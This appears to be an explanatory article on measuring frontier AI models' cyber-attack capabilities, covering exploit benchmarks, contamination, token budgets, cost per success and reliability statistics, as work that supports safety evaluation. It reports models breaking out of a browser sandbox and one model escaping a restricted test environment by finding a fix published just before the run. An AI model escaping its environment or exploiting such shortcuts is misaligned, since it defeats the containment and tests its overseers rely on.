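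*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) deals with contamination differently. It collects 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model is given an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into an attack that retrieves a protected flag. An AI judge reads the record of the run and rejects the attack if the model used a different flaw or copied a public exploit. GPT-6 Astra's switch from the 2023 flaw to the 2024 one would have failed this check. OpenAI used a revised version with 869 challenges, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. Some of the benchmark's authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Wang and colleagues say the academic authors designed it.

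The judge can recognise a copied exploit more easily than a remembered idea. A model that has read how someone attacked a flaw may write its own code but still know most of the answer before it starts, so ExploitGym's scores could partly reflect memory.

Rolling tests like OpenAI's are practical because much of the work is automatic. Lee and Brumley wrote a program that takes the identifier of a V8 flaw and prepares the test environment. It also locks the versions of all supporting software so someone can rebuild the same test years later. But the checkpoints are specific to V8, and other target software would need its own.

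These rolling tests measure how well a model could attack people who haven't yet installed an update, and defenders can use the results to decide how quickly to install one. They don't measure whether a model can find flaws on its own, because it receives the patch, which *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls a roadmap to the flaw.

### How much of the gap is memory?

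GPT-6 Astra's scores on the old and new versions of ExploitBench differ by 61 points, and memory is only one possible reason.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. On the original, OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if the model runs its own code in any of five attempts. The new score appears to be an average over attempts, because a count of solved flaws out of 20 would be a multiple of 5%. If GPT-6 Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw in every attempt, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on 1 − 0.61^5, or 92%, of the flaws. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, its score after five attempts would still be about 39%. Under the original scoring, the new result could therefore be anywhere from about 39% to 92%, so memory and difficulty together could account for 8 to 61 points of the difference.

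The new version is probably also harder. Its targets include official Chrome releases as well as V8. OpenAI says some of the 20 flaws may not allow a model to run its own code under the test's conditions. If five didn't, a perfect model would score at most 75%.

OpenAI has described one task in which the model relied on memory but hasn't said how many there were, so readers can't calculate memory's share from the published figures. The figures do show that GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting V8 flaws it hasn't seen (39.0% versus 11.5%). General knowledge of earlier V8 attacks probably helped, but human experts rely on that too, and it counts as skill.

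An evaluator could separate the effect of memory from a difference in difficulty by adding an older model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public, and scoring all the runs the same way. If the older model solved 30% of the first set and 20% of the second, the first set would be about 10 points easier. If a newer model, trained after the first set became public, solved 70% and 40%, memory would account for about 20 points of its 30-point gap. This works only if neither model scores close to 0% or 100%, so the original ExploitBench is no longer suitable for GPT-6 Astra.

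Rolling tests are also small. Three months of V8 flaws yielded 20 tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 39% has a standard error of up to 11 points if those tasks are treated as a sample of V8 flaws in general. An evaluator could collect flaws for longer to get more tasks, but the next model may have trained on the earliest ones.

Some evaluators rely on private tasks instead. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code, using 262 files made from 19 privately developed programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, so keeping the programs private didn't prevent saturation. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports on 100 private web challenges that leave far more room for improvement. As of 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led its ranking with 22 solved, but the ranking didn't include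 GPT-6 Astra. BB Arena also sells similar challenges to AI companies as training data, so the value of its scores depends on keeping the two collections separate.

### What to do with the flaws a model finds

A successful run on current software can leave the evaluator with a working attack on a product that millions of people use. Irregular and OpenAI both say they are reporting their models' discoveries to the maintainers, and they withhold the technical details. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra write the vulnerability reports and propose patches.

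Keeping vulnerabilities secret until they are fixed protects users but prevents readers from checking the evaluator's claims. An evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash of each report immediately and the report itself after the fix. Anyone could then confirm that the evaluator had the report on the date it claimed.

Disclosing a flaw also leads to a public fix, which makes the challenge unsuitable for testing discovery in other models later. But waiting to report the flaw until those models have tried the challenge leaves users exposed. It is better to run the models at the same time, report each flaw as soon as someone confirms it, and stop using that challenge to measure discovery. The evaluator then has to replace each challenge that a model solves by finding a new flaw.

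Sometimes the answer becomes public just before a run. In an earlier FrontierCyber challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol had to run code outside a restricted environment. It looked through the environment's source code and found a fix that developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the flaw, and the model completed the attack five hours after the fix appeared. Users received the update four days later. A real attacker could have done the same, so the run is good evidence about attacking unpatched software but not about discovering flaws. To measure discovery, the evaluator should give the model a copy of the source code without any changes made after the installed version.

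Grading takes longer than in tests with a fixed answer. ExploitBench checks a submission automatically, usually within seconds. In FrontierCyber, an expert may need to read a long record to decide whether a failed run contains a real discovery. GPT-6 Astra left 140 challenges unsolved, so reading one run of each would take 140 hours at one hour per run. Evaluators could reduce this time by reading every run that revealed a marker and a random sample of the others.

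### When nobody solves a challenge

On a current system, the success rate combines two quantities:

P(success) = P(an exploitable flaw exists) × P(the model exploits one, if it exists)

A model that solves 10% of a set of challenges could be exploiting every flaw in mostly secure systems, or a small fraction of the flaws in very insecure ones. FrontierCyber scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than as absolute measures. GPT-6 Astra's results show that at least 86 of the 226 challenges were solvable, but nobody knows how many of the other 140 are. If the 86 include all 34 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved, the older model solved about 40% of the challenges known to be solvable.

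A failure may also reflect the conditions of the test. OpenAI's experts ran their own trials on a browser and an operating-system kernel, giving GPT-6 Astra web access and up to 64 additional agents. They supervised the model but gave it no ideas. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, although the experts then found that this build lacked some of the normal defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. On the hardened kernel, the model gained higher privileges within 12 hours. Irregular's finding that no attack succeeded on a fully hardened target therefore doesn't show a general limit on what the model can do.

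Evaluators can estimate how many challenges are solvable by including some with known solutions, such as software versions with flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends. The model should not receive the fix or any other hint. If it solves 80% of the challenges with known solutions but only 10% of those on current versions, many of the current systems may have no flaw within reach. The comparison is imperfect because flaws that are still hidden are probably harder to find than those already disclosed.

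## Choosing and reporting the compute budget

OpenAI's experts let GPT-6 Astra work for 29 hours before it broke out of the browser. If they had stopped it after ten hours, they would have recorded a failure. Every test needs a limit, usually a number of tokens, and a low limit understates what newer models can do more than it does for older ones.

### Why a token limit hits the longest tasks hardest

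A token count normally includes everything a model reads as well as what it writes. At each step the scaffold sends the model the record of its work so far, so the count includes the same text many times. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model has processed about 2.5 million tokens after 50 steps, which is AISI's whole budget for a narrow task. After 100 steps it has processed about 10 million, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the tokens.

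This growth slows when the scaffold replaces older parts of the record with a summary, a technique called compaction. In AISI's main paper on the subject, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold did this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Without compaction, the record would outgrow what the model can read at once, and the model could not use a budget of tens of millions of tokens.

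AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, compares the number of tokens models use with the time people take on 78 narrow cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens across all models. Even these runs used more tokens on tasks that take people longer, although individual tasks varied a lot. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks while leaving enough for short ones. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator using a 10 million token limit would have recorded no completions, even for Claude Mythos Preview.

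Models can use more tokens on long tasks without becoming less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates cost increases that come from longer tasks from those that come from using more tokens on the same task. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a task that is ten times as long, its cost per hour of human work stays the same. That cost rises tenfold if the model uses ten times as many tokens on the same task. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by dividing the cost of a run by the cost of an expert's time on the same task.

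### A power law that doesn't fit its own examples

It would help to know in advance how many tokens a task needs. AISI describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It adds that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and week-long work billions. The natural reading is:

tokens = a × (human time)^k, with k between 0.7 and 1.0

An hour-long task should need between 60^0.7 (about 18) and 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. If the one-minute task uses 5,000 tokens, the hour-long one would use 90,000 to 300,000. A thousandfold increase, from thousands of tokens to millions, would require an exponent of about 1.7.

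AISI doesn't say whether it predicted tokens from human time or human time from tokens. If it predicted human time from tokens, inverting the equation changes the exponent from 0.7 to 1/0.7, or 1.43. An hour-long task would then need about 350 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, enough to go from 3,000 tokens to a million. But a 40-hour task would need only about 200 million, still well short of billions. Inverting the equation is also wrong when the data are noisy, because the exponents from the two possible regressions multiply to the square of the correlation between the logged variables. With a correlation of 0.8, both exponents could be 0.8, whereas inverting one would give 1.25 for the other.

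The sample may also bias the exponent. A task that needs more tokens than the limit allows has no successful run, so it can't appear in the data. Leaving out these tasks probably makes the fitted line too shallow.

The Last Ones allows a rough check of AISI's figures. It took 30 million tokens for about 20 hours of expert work, or 1.5 million per hour, which agrees with AISI's "millions" for an hour-long task. If token use is proportional to expert time (an exponent of 1), a one-minute task would take 25,000 tokens and a 40-hour task 60 million. AISI's figures for one-minute and week-long tasks therefore look doubtful, although one network is little evidence. Until AISI publishes the full analysis, evaluators should fit the relation between tokens and expert time on their own tasks rather than set budgets from these round numbers.

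### The capability curve

A capability curve shows the share of runs that succeed within each token budget, up to the limit. To plot one, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. A run that first succeeds after 8 million tokens counts as a failure at 5 million and a success at 10 million, so one set of long runs provides the results for all smaller budgets.

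The cyber data in the paper cover ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 narrow tasks. Each model had five runs per task with up to 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at the token limit. Five of the models also attempted The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. Three of these were still improving at the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low number of steps and Mythos Preview at a high number.

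AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular from March 2026, found that raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let models solve another 8% or so of the tasks. In a suite of 71, that would be about six tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens gained about as much as going from 2.5 to 5 million but used ten times as many extra tokens.

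A curve can rise for different reasons, so McFadyen and colleagues split progress between models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them. On the narrow cyber tasks, newer models improved in all three, with larger gains in reach and reliability on the harder tasks.

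The two-run rule affects the first two measures. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt succeeds at least twice in five attempts only 26% of the time, so most such tasks would count as out of reach. That is a serious omission if one successful attack would cross a safety threshold. Measured reliability can't be lower than 40% for any task within reach, because each has at least two successes in five attempts. Evaluators should also publish the number of tasks solved exactly once.

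More tokens don't help equally in every field. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, raising the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points to the score. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit.

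*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that longer runs can make results worse. Its agents started from scratch at each budget and had to keep working until it ran out. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, partly because agents abandoned correct answers. AISI's curves can't show such a fall, because a success counts whatever the model does afterwards. This scoring is reasonable for cyber tasks, where an attacker usually knows when an attack has worked and can stop. It would be misleading for a task such as writing a vulnerability report, where nobody tells the model which draft was right.

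### How much the budget changes a time horizon

The best models' 80% time horizon is roughly 2 hours at the 2.5 million tokens AISI uses for its main trend, and 14 hours at 50 million. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. For one recent but less capable model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the budget also changes the trend. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the low-budget doubling time for those models were 4.7 months, the high-budget one would be 4.7 / 1.6, or about 2.9 months. The low-budget rate describes progress at a fixed number of tokens, and the high-budget rate is closer to what a well-funded attacker would experience, so neither is the single correct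 rate.

The 14-hour estimate is somewhat doubtful, though, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. The estimate extends the fitted curve past the data, and AISI had said in May that time horizons became impossible to calculate without the 2.5 million limit. AISI now fits the curve with a penalty, which always gives a finite estimate but also affects its value. The steeper trend is doubtful for the same reason, since it depends on the newest models. There is good evidence that larger budgets lengthen the horizon, but the size of the effect is uncertain for the strongest models.

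Lyptus found a similar effect on its own tasks. The Decoder reports that the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens. However, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. If so, those tasks got a second attempt as well as a larger budget.

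A second attempt can have a large effect by itself. If attempts were independent, a model with a 29% chance of success per attempt would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in two. The 50% horizon would move to the task length at which a single attempt succeeds 29% of the time. Under the time-horizon formula, that length is 8.6 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 5.7 hours with a slope of 1. Attempts at the same task tend to give the same result, so the real effect was probably smaller, but it can't be separated from the effect of the tokens using the published figures. Running every task once with a budget of 10 million tokens, and also scoring the same runs at 2 million, would have avoided the problem.

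### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 100 million tokens can spend them on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 10 million each. A long attempt lets the model recover from mistakes and build on what it has learned. Separate attempts help when a model makes an early mistake it never recovers from. On The Last Ones, ten attempts of 10 million tokens would all have failed, since no model finished with fewer than 30 million.

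If a model solves a task 30% of the time with 10 million tokens, two independent attempts succeed at least once 51% of the time. One attempt with 20 million tokens is better only if it succeeds more often than that. Evaluators have to compare the two options task by task, because a second attempt doesn't help on tasks that the model always or never solves.

McFadyen and colleagues compared using a token budget on one long attempt with splitting it across several shorter ones, on their five non-cyber benchmarks. TerminalBench, where models work on a command line, is probably the closest to cyber tasks. Models solved 65.7% of its tasks on average with one attempt of 10 million tokens, and 72.0% with ten attempts of 1 million each. But Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget.

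*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggests when to stop a run and start a new attempt. It tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The best of ten independent attempts has the same odds of beating a single further attempt, so repeating short attempts gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. In every system, long runs gained less than this at the largest budgets. Once a run's gains fall below this rate, the remaining tokens are better used on a new attempt.

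This advice works only if someone can pick out the best attempt. The grading program does this in a cyber test, but failed attempts can hurt a real attacker by alerting the defenders.

### The scaffold sets its own limit

A model can't make good use of a large budget if the scaffold doesn't preserve a record of the model's work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from outside cyber, on a set of unfamiliar games. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and cost $26,098 to run. With a scaffold that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's record, it scored 98.6% and cost $17,332.

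The scaffold also changed how much extra reasoning appeared to help. Depending on the effort setting, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard scaffold, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the other. An evaluator who tested only one scaffold would have misjudged how much extra reasoning helped with the other.

McFadyen and colleagues accept that a flat curve may reflect their simple scaffold rather than the model. An evaluator testing a model against a safety threshold should therefore also try the best available scaffolds, including the developer's own, and publish the result next to the simple scaffold's score.

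### Finding a budget that is large enough

AISI is working on what it calls a "minimum informative budget". It looks for this budget by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more compute. An evaluator can do this with one set of runs at the highest affordable limit, then read off the reach at each smaller budget. The figures below are invented and assume a suite of 70 tasks.

| Tokens per attempt | Tasks within model A's reach | Tasks within model B's reach |
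|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 46 | 47 |
| 5 million | 50 | 53 |
| 10 million | 53 | 58 |
| 20 million | 54 | 62 |
| 40 million | 54 | 66 |

Model A's reach stops rising at 20 million tokens, so its minimum informative budget is about 20 million with this scaffold. Model B's reach is still rising at the limit, so the evaluator should report "at least 66 of 70". At 2.5 million tokens, the two models look almost equal.

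The evaluator needs a rule for deciding when a curve is flat. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain over the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a rate per tenfold increase:

rate = (success at the limit − success at half the limit) / log10(2)

They call growth weak if the rate is below one percentage point. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, or 355 runs in total, one success in the second half of the budget gives a rate of 0.94 points and two give 1.9, so two late successes are enough to classify a model as still improving. This threshold is cautious, because an evaluator will more often treat a score that has levelled off as a lower bound than treat one that is still rising as final. But evaluators should report the number of late successes next to the verdict.

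When the curve stays flat at zero on a long task without milestones, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is still advancing, so they should continue to a budget based on how long the task takes a human before treating zero as the model's limit. A sweep that counted only completions of The Last Ones, for example, would have recorded none at 5, 10 or 20 million tokens, and an evaluator might have stopped there.

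A model's results may depend on its time limit as well as its token budget. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break cryptographic schemes. When the time limit rose from two hours to sixteen, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went from 42 to 47 successes out of 49 on the easiest tier. One attack took 8.9 hours. *CryptanalysisBench* attributes the gains to having time to build and run attacks, not to new skill in cryptanalysis. A program can run for hours while the model uses hardly any tokens, so evaluators should publish the time limit, the number of steps allowed and the available computing power along with the token budget.

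The published settings should also state whether the model is told if its answer is right. In AISI's cyber runs, the model was told and could keep trying. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, answering repeatedly raised scores by 9 percentage points without such feedback and by 25 with it. Such feedback is realistic when an attacker can see that an exploit works, but less so in a long attack where the attacker can't tell whether a stolen file is the right one.

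### Can cheap runs predict expensive ones?

Large budgets are affordable for narrow tasks. In March, AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which is little compared with the cost of building the suite.

Very long tasks can be expensive to evaluate. On MirrorCode, the set of programming tasks mentioned earlier, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would take an engineer weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, running each of 70 tasks five times, with a billion tokens per run, would cost about $800,000. Predicting the results from cheaper runs would save most of this, but AISI lists such prediction as an open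 question.

Success rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the budget, so results at smaller budgets can be extrapolated to larger ones, but the estimate can be too high or too low. On the ranges, AISI's earlier study of seven models found gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens, with no levelling off. Mythos Preview's curve on The Last Ones, however, levelled off before 100 million, so extrapolating from its early results would have overestimated the later ones. Conversely, if models need at least 30 million tokens to finish a task, extrapolating from smaller budgets would predict that they never finish it.

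Evaluators could test a forecasting method on existing data by fitting it to results up to 10 million tokens and comparing its forecast with the known results at 50 million. AISI has suitable data for ten models. Evaluators would still need to check the method on each new generation, because newer models gain more from large budgets than the models used to develop it. Until forecasts pass these tests, a sensible compromise is to give every task a moderate budget, extend only the runs that fail, and add a few full-length runs on the longest tasks.

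### Counting the cost of each success

Irregular proposed a measure that combines reliability and price. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it fails on average (1 − p) / p times for every success. The expected cost is:

cost per success = cost of a successful run + cost of a failed run × (1 − p) / p

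Failed runs often use more compute than successful ones because they continue until the budget runs out. The following example compares two invented models attempting the same task.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 25% |
| Cost of a successful run | $100 | $20 |
| Cost of a failed run | $300 | $40 |
| Failures per success | 0.25 | 3 |
| Expected cost per success | $175 | $140 |

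Model A costs five times as much as model B when only successful runs are counted, but only 25% more when failed runs are included. If each failure also cost the attacker $50, for example to replace a blocked server, model A would cost about $188 and model B $290. Model B is less reliable, so it is cheaper only when each failure costs little.

Help Net Security gives median Zero Energy costs of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures need almost no adjustment for failures, but calculating cost per success requires the average, not the median. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, so costs varied widely, and a few expensive runs could put the average well above $168.

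GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12 runs, so its cost per success has no finite estimate, but an evaluator can still give a lower limit. The formula for perfect records gives an upper limit of 26% on the success rate. If each run cost $200, the cost per success would be at least about $750.

AISI and Irregular also use the measure to choose a budget. When the limit on each run is very low, few runs succeed and each success is expensive. When it is very high, the evaluator pays for long runs that have already gone wrong. Suppose an average run costs $4 and succeeds 5% of the time at a low limit, $15 and 30% at a medium limit, and $35 and 40% at a high limit. Each success then costs $80 at the low limit, $50 at the medium limit and about $88 at the high limit. The medium limit suits an estimate of what an attack would cost, but it misses a quarter of the successes available at the high limit, which matters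 when testing a model against a safety threshold.

Runs with equal token budgets can also differ widely in cost. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for a cyber range run of 100 million tokens: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek. Comparing models at equal token budgets shows how well each uses its tokens, but a comparison at equal cost is needed to show which one a cost-conscious attacker would choose. Because prices change, reports should give the date and token count with any dollar cost.

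## Measuring reliability over long tasks

Cost per success is a useful measure when an attacker can keep trying until an attack works. If the attacker gets only one chance, the success rate of a single attempt matters more than its cost. Evaluators therefore need to measure both whether a model can ever complete a long task and whether it does so every time.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

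If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the two chances over k attempts are:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success every time) = p^k

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all of them. For an agent with a 60% success rate, three independent attempts give a pass@3 of 94% and a pass^3 of 22%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which uses ten runs on each of 500 tasks, treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on an agent's ability and pass^k as a pessimistic one.

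With only a few runs, putting the observed success rate into these formulas gives biased estimates. Counting groups of runs is better. Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. Of these groups, 20 contain only successes and 4 contain only failures, so the estimated chance is 17% that all three runs succeed and 97% that at least one does.

The two measures can distinguish models with the same average success rate. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 50%. Over four attempts, A is expected to solve about 94% of the tasks at least once but only about 6% every time. For B, both figures are 50%.

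*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four runs is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for a model, the slopes of METR's curves would make it five to eight times shorter. The actual reduction is smaller because models tend to solve the same tasks each time.

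Which question matters depends on what a failure costs the attacker. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the attacker, who otherwise tries again. If attempts are independent and unlimited, the chance of succeeding before the defenders notice is:

P(success before exposure) = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Success rate per attempt | 1% of failures expose the attacker | 10% do | All do |
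|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 5% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 30% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker who can retry with little risk of detection only needs a model that succeeds occasionally, so evaluators should report whether the model succeeded at least once in k runs. If the first failure exposes the attacker, the single-attempt success rate is the right measure. An attacker who must break into several targets without alerting any of them needs a model that succeeds every time. A model with a 90% chance of success on each target has a 35% chance of breaking into ten in a row.

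### Consistency and success

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors ask for more than a high success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) applies the same approach to AI agents and defines twelve measures. These cover consistency between identical runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and how much harm those failures do.

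Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if the model always or never solves it, and 0 if it solves it in exactly half of the runs. With few runs, the score is too high on average. For example, a task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but with five runs its average score is 0.2.

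Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more reliable on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. Their different definitions of reliability may explain part of the disagreement. When a model that never solved a task starts to solve it in three of five runs, Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.04 on that task. By McFadyen and colleagues' definition, the task has only now come within reach, with a reliability of 60%. Because a model that always fails is perfectly consistent, a consistency score is useful only alongside the success rate.

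The robustness measures would be useful in cyber tests. Rabanser and colleagues repeat tasks with tool failures, rearranged data or reworded instructions, then divide the success rate under these changes by the original rate. On a simulated network, the evaluator could change the machines' names and addresses or make a tool time out. The ability to predict failure also matters, because a model that predicts that an attempt will fail can stop before triggering an alarm.

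### What a handful of runs can show

Evaluators often have only ten or twelve runs of a long attack, so the exact 95% interval for the success rate is very wide. The interval is calculated in the same way as the earlier limits for perfect records.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

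GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, support a success rate above about 74% on that network. Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, which is compatible with no improvement between them. By Fisher's exact test, which takes the total of nine successes as given, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time.

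The true uncertainty may be larger still. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, note that repeated evaluations often vary more than these intervals assume, especially with agents. One possible reason is that runs launched together share an equipment fault. Zhao checked METR's data for this and found no clear sign that runs from the same batch agreed more than runs from different batches, but the check would have detected a correlation of 0.1 no more than 13% of the time. Spreading the runs over several days and machines is a simple precaution.

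High reliability is expensive to demonstrate. To show a success rate above 99% with one-sided 95% confidence, a model needs 299 successes in a row, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. If it fails once, the evaluator needs 473 runs in total. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and take 192 days on one copy of the network. Twelve copies would cut the time to 16 days.

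### Predicting high reliability from the 50% horizon

Evaluators could avoid expensive direct tests by calculating a 99% horizon from the 50% horizon they already have, but they would have to make an assumption about how success falls with task length.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. He suggested that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, with minutes measured in human working time. The chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far, is called the hazard. If it is constant, success falls exponentially:

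P(success) = 2^(−t / h50)

Here t is the human time for the task and h50 is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 64% of two-hour tasks. The horizon at any success rate q is:

horizon at q = h50 × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

This gives an 80% horizon that is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon that is 0.0145 times, or about 1/69 of, the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon therefore lags the 50% horizon by about six doublings, which would take more than two years at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

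Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under the exponential curve, a model's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a sixth and a quarter across models, so the exponential curve usually overestimates the 80% horizon.

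Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard rate. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data, which adds a shape parameter to the exponential curve. A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a lower value gives a hazard that falls as the task goes on. The fitted shape was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

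The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but they differ on very short and very long tasks. The table compares three curves for a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours. The Weibull curve uses the shape parameter that gives it the same 80% horizon as the logistic curve.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6% |
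| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 48 minutes | 71 seconds | 23% |
| Weibull, shape 0.71 | 48 minutes | 36 seconds | 16% |

Even when the last two curves have the same 50% and 80% horizons, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two. Ord reports a 20-fold difference for the curves fitted to METR's data. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

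### Can the data show how the hazard changes?

A falling curve of this kind can appear even when the hazard is constant within every task. In a footnote to his first paper, Ord noted that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It then succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 45% at four hours would give only 4% at 16 hours. The combined success rate falls more slowly because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier group.

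Zhao proved that a curve like METR's can never rule out a rising hazard within tasks, however much data it is based on. It can rule out a constant hazard only if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative. If the hazard is constant within a task, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a similar task twice as long. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it also holds for a mixture. The task length at which both runs succeed half the time should therefore be half the ordinary 50% horizon. A shorter length would point to a falling hazard, and a longer one to a rising hazard.

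In METR's run-level data, no model's drop was clearly larger than half. The drop was clearly smaller than half for the five strongest models in the original release, and for three of the five strong models in the later release that Zhao could test with runs from different batches. When he kept only tasks on which METR had timed people, the drop was not clearly smaller than half for any of the ten strong models, so part of the result may come from estimated task lengths.

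The apparent rise in hazard could also mean that the model knows how to do some tasks and not others. If a model always solves some tasks and never solves others, requiring two successes doesn't shorten the horizon at all, and by this test the hazard seems to rise steeply. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which Zhao could not verify.

The best way to tell whether an agent's chance of failure stays constant over a long task is to vary the length of the same task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with 10,664 runs on artificial tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve had the same chance of failure at every added step. In the other eight, a threshold or cliff curve fit best, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length. How quickly success fell depended almost as much on the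 type of task as on the model.

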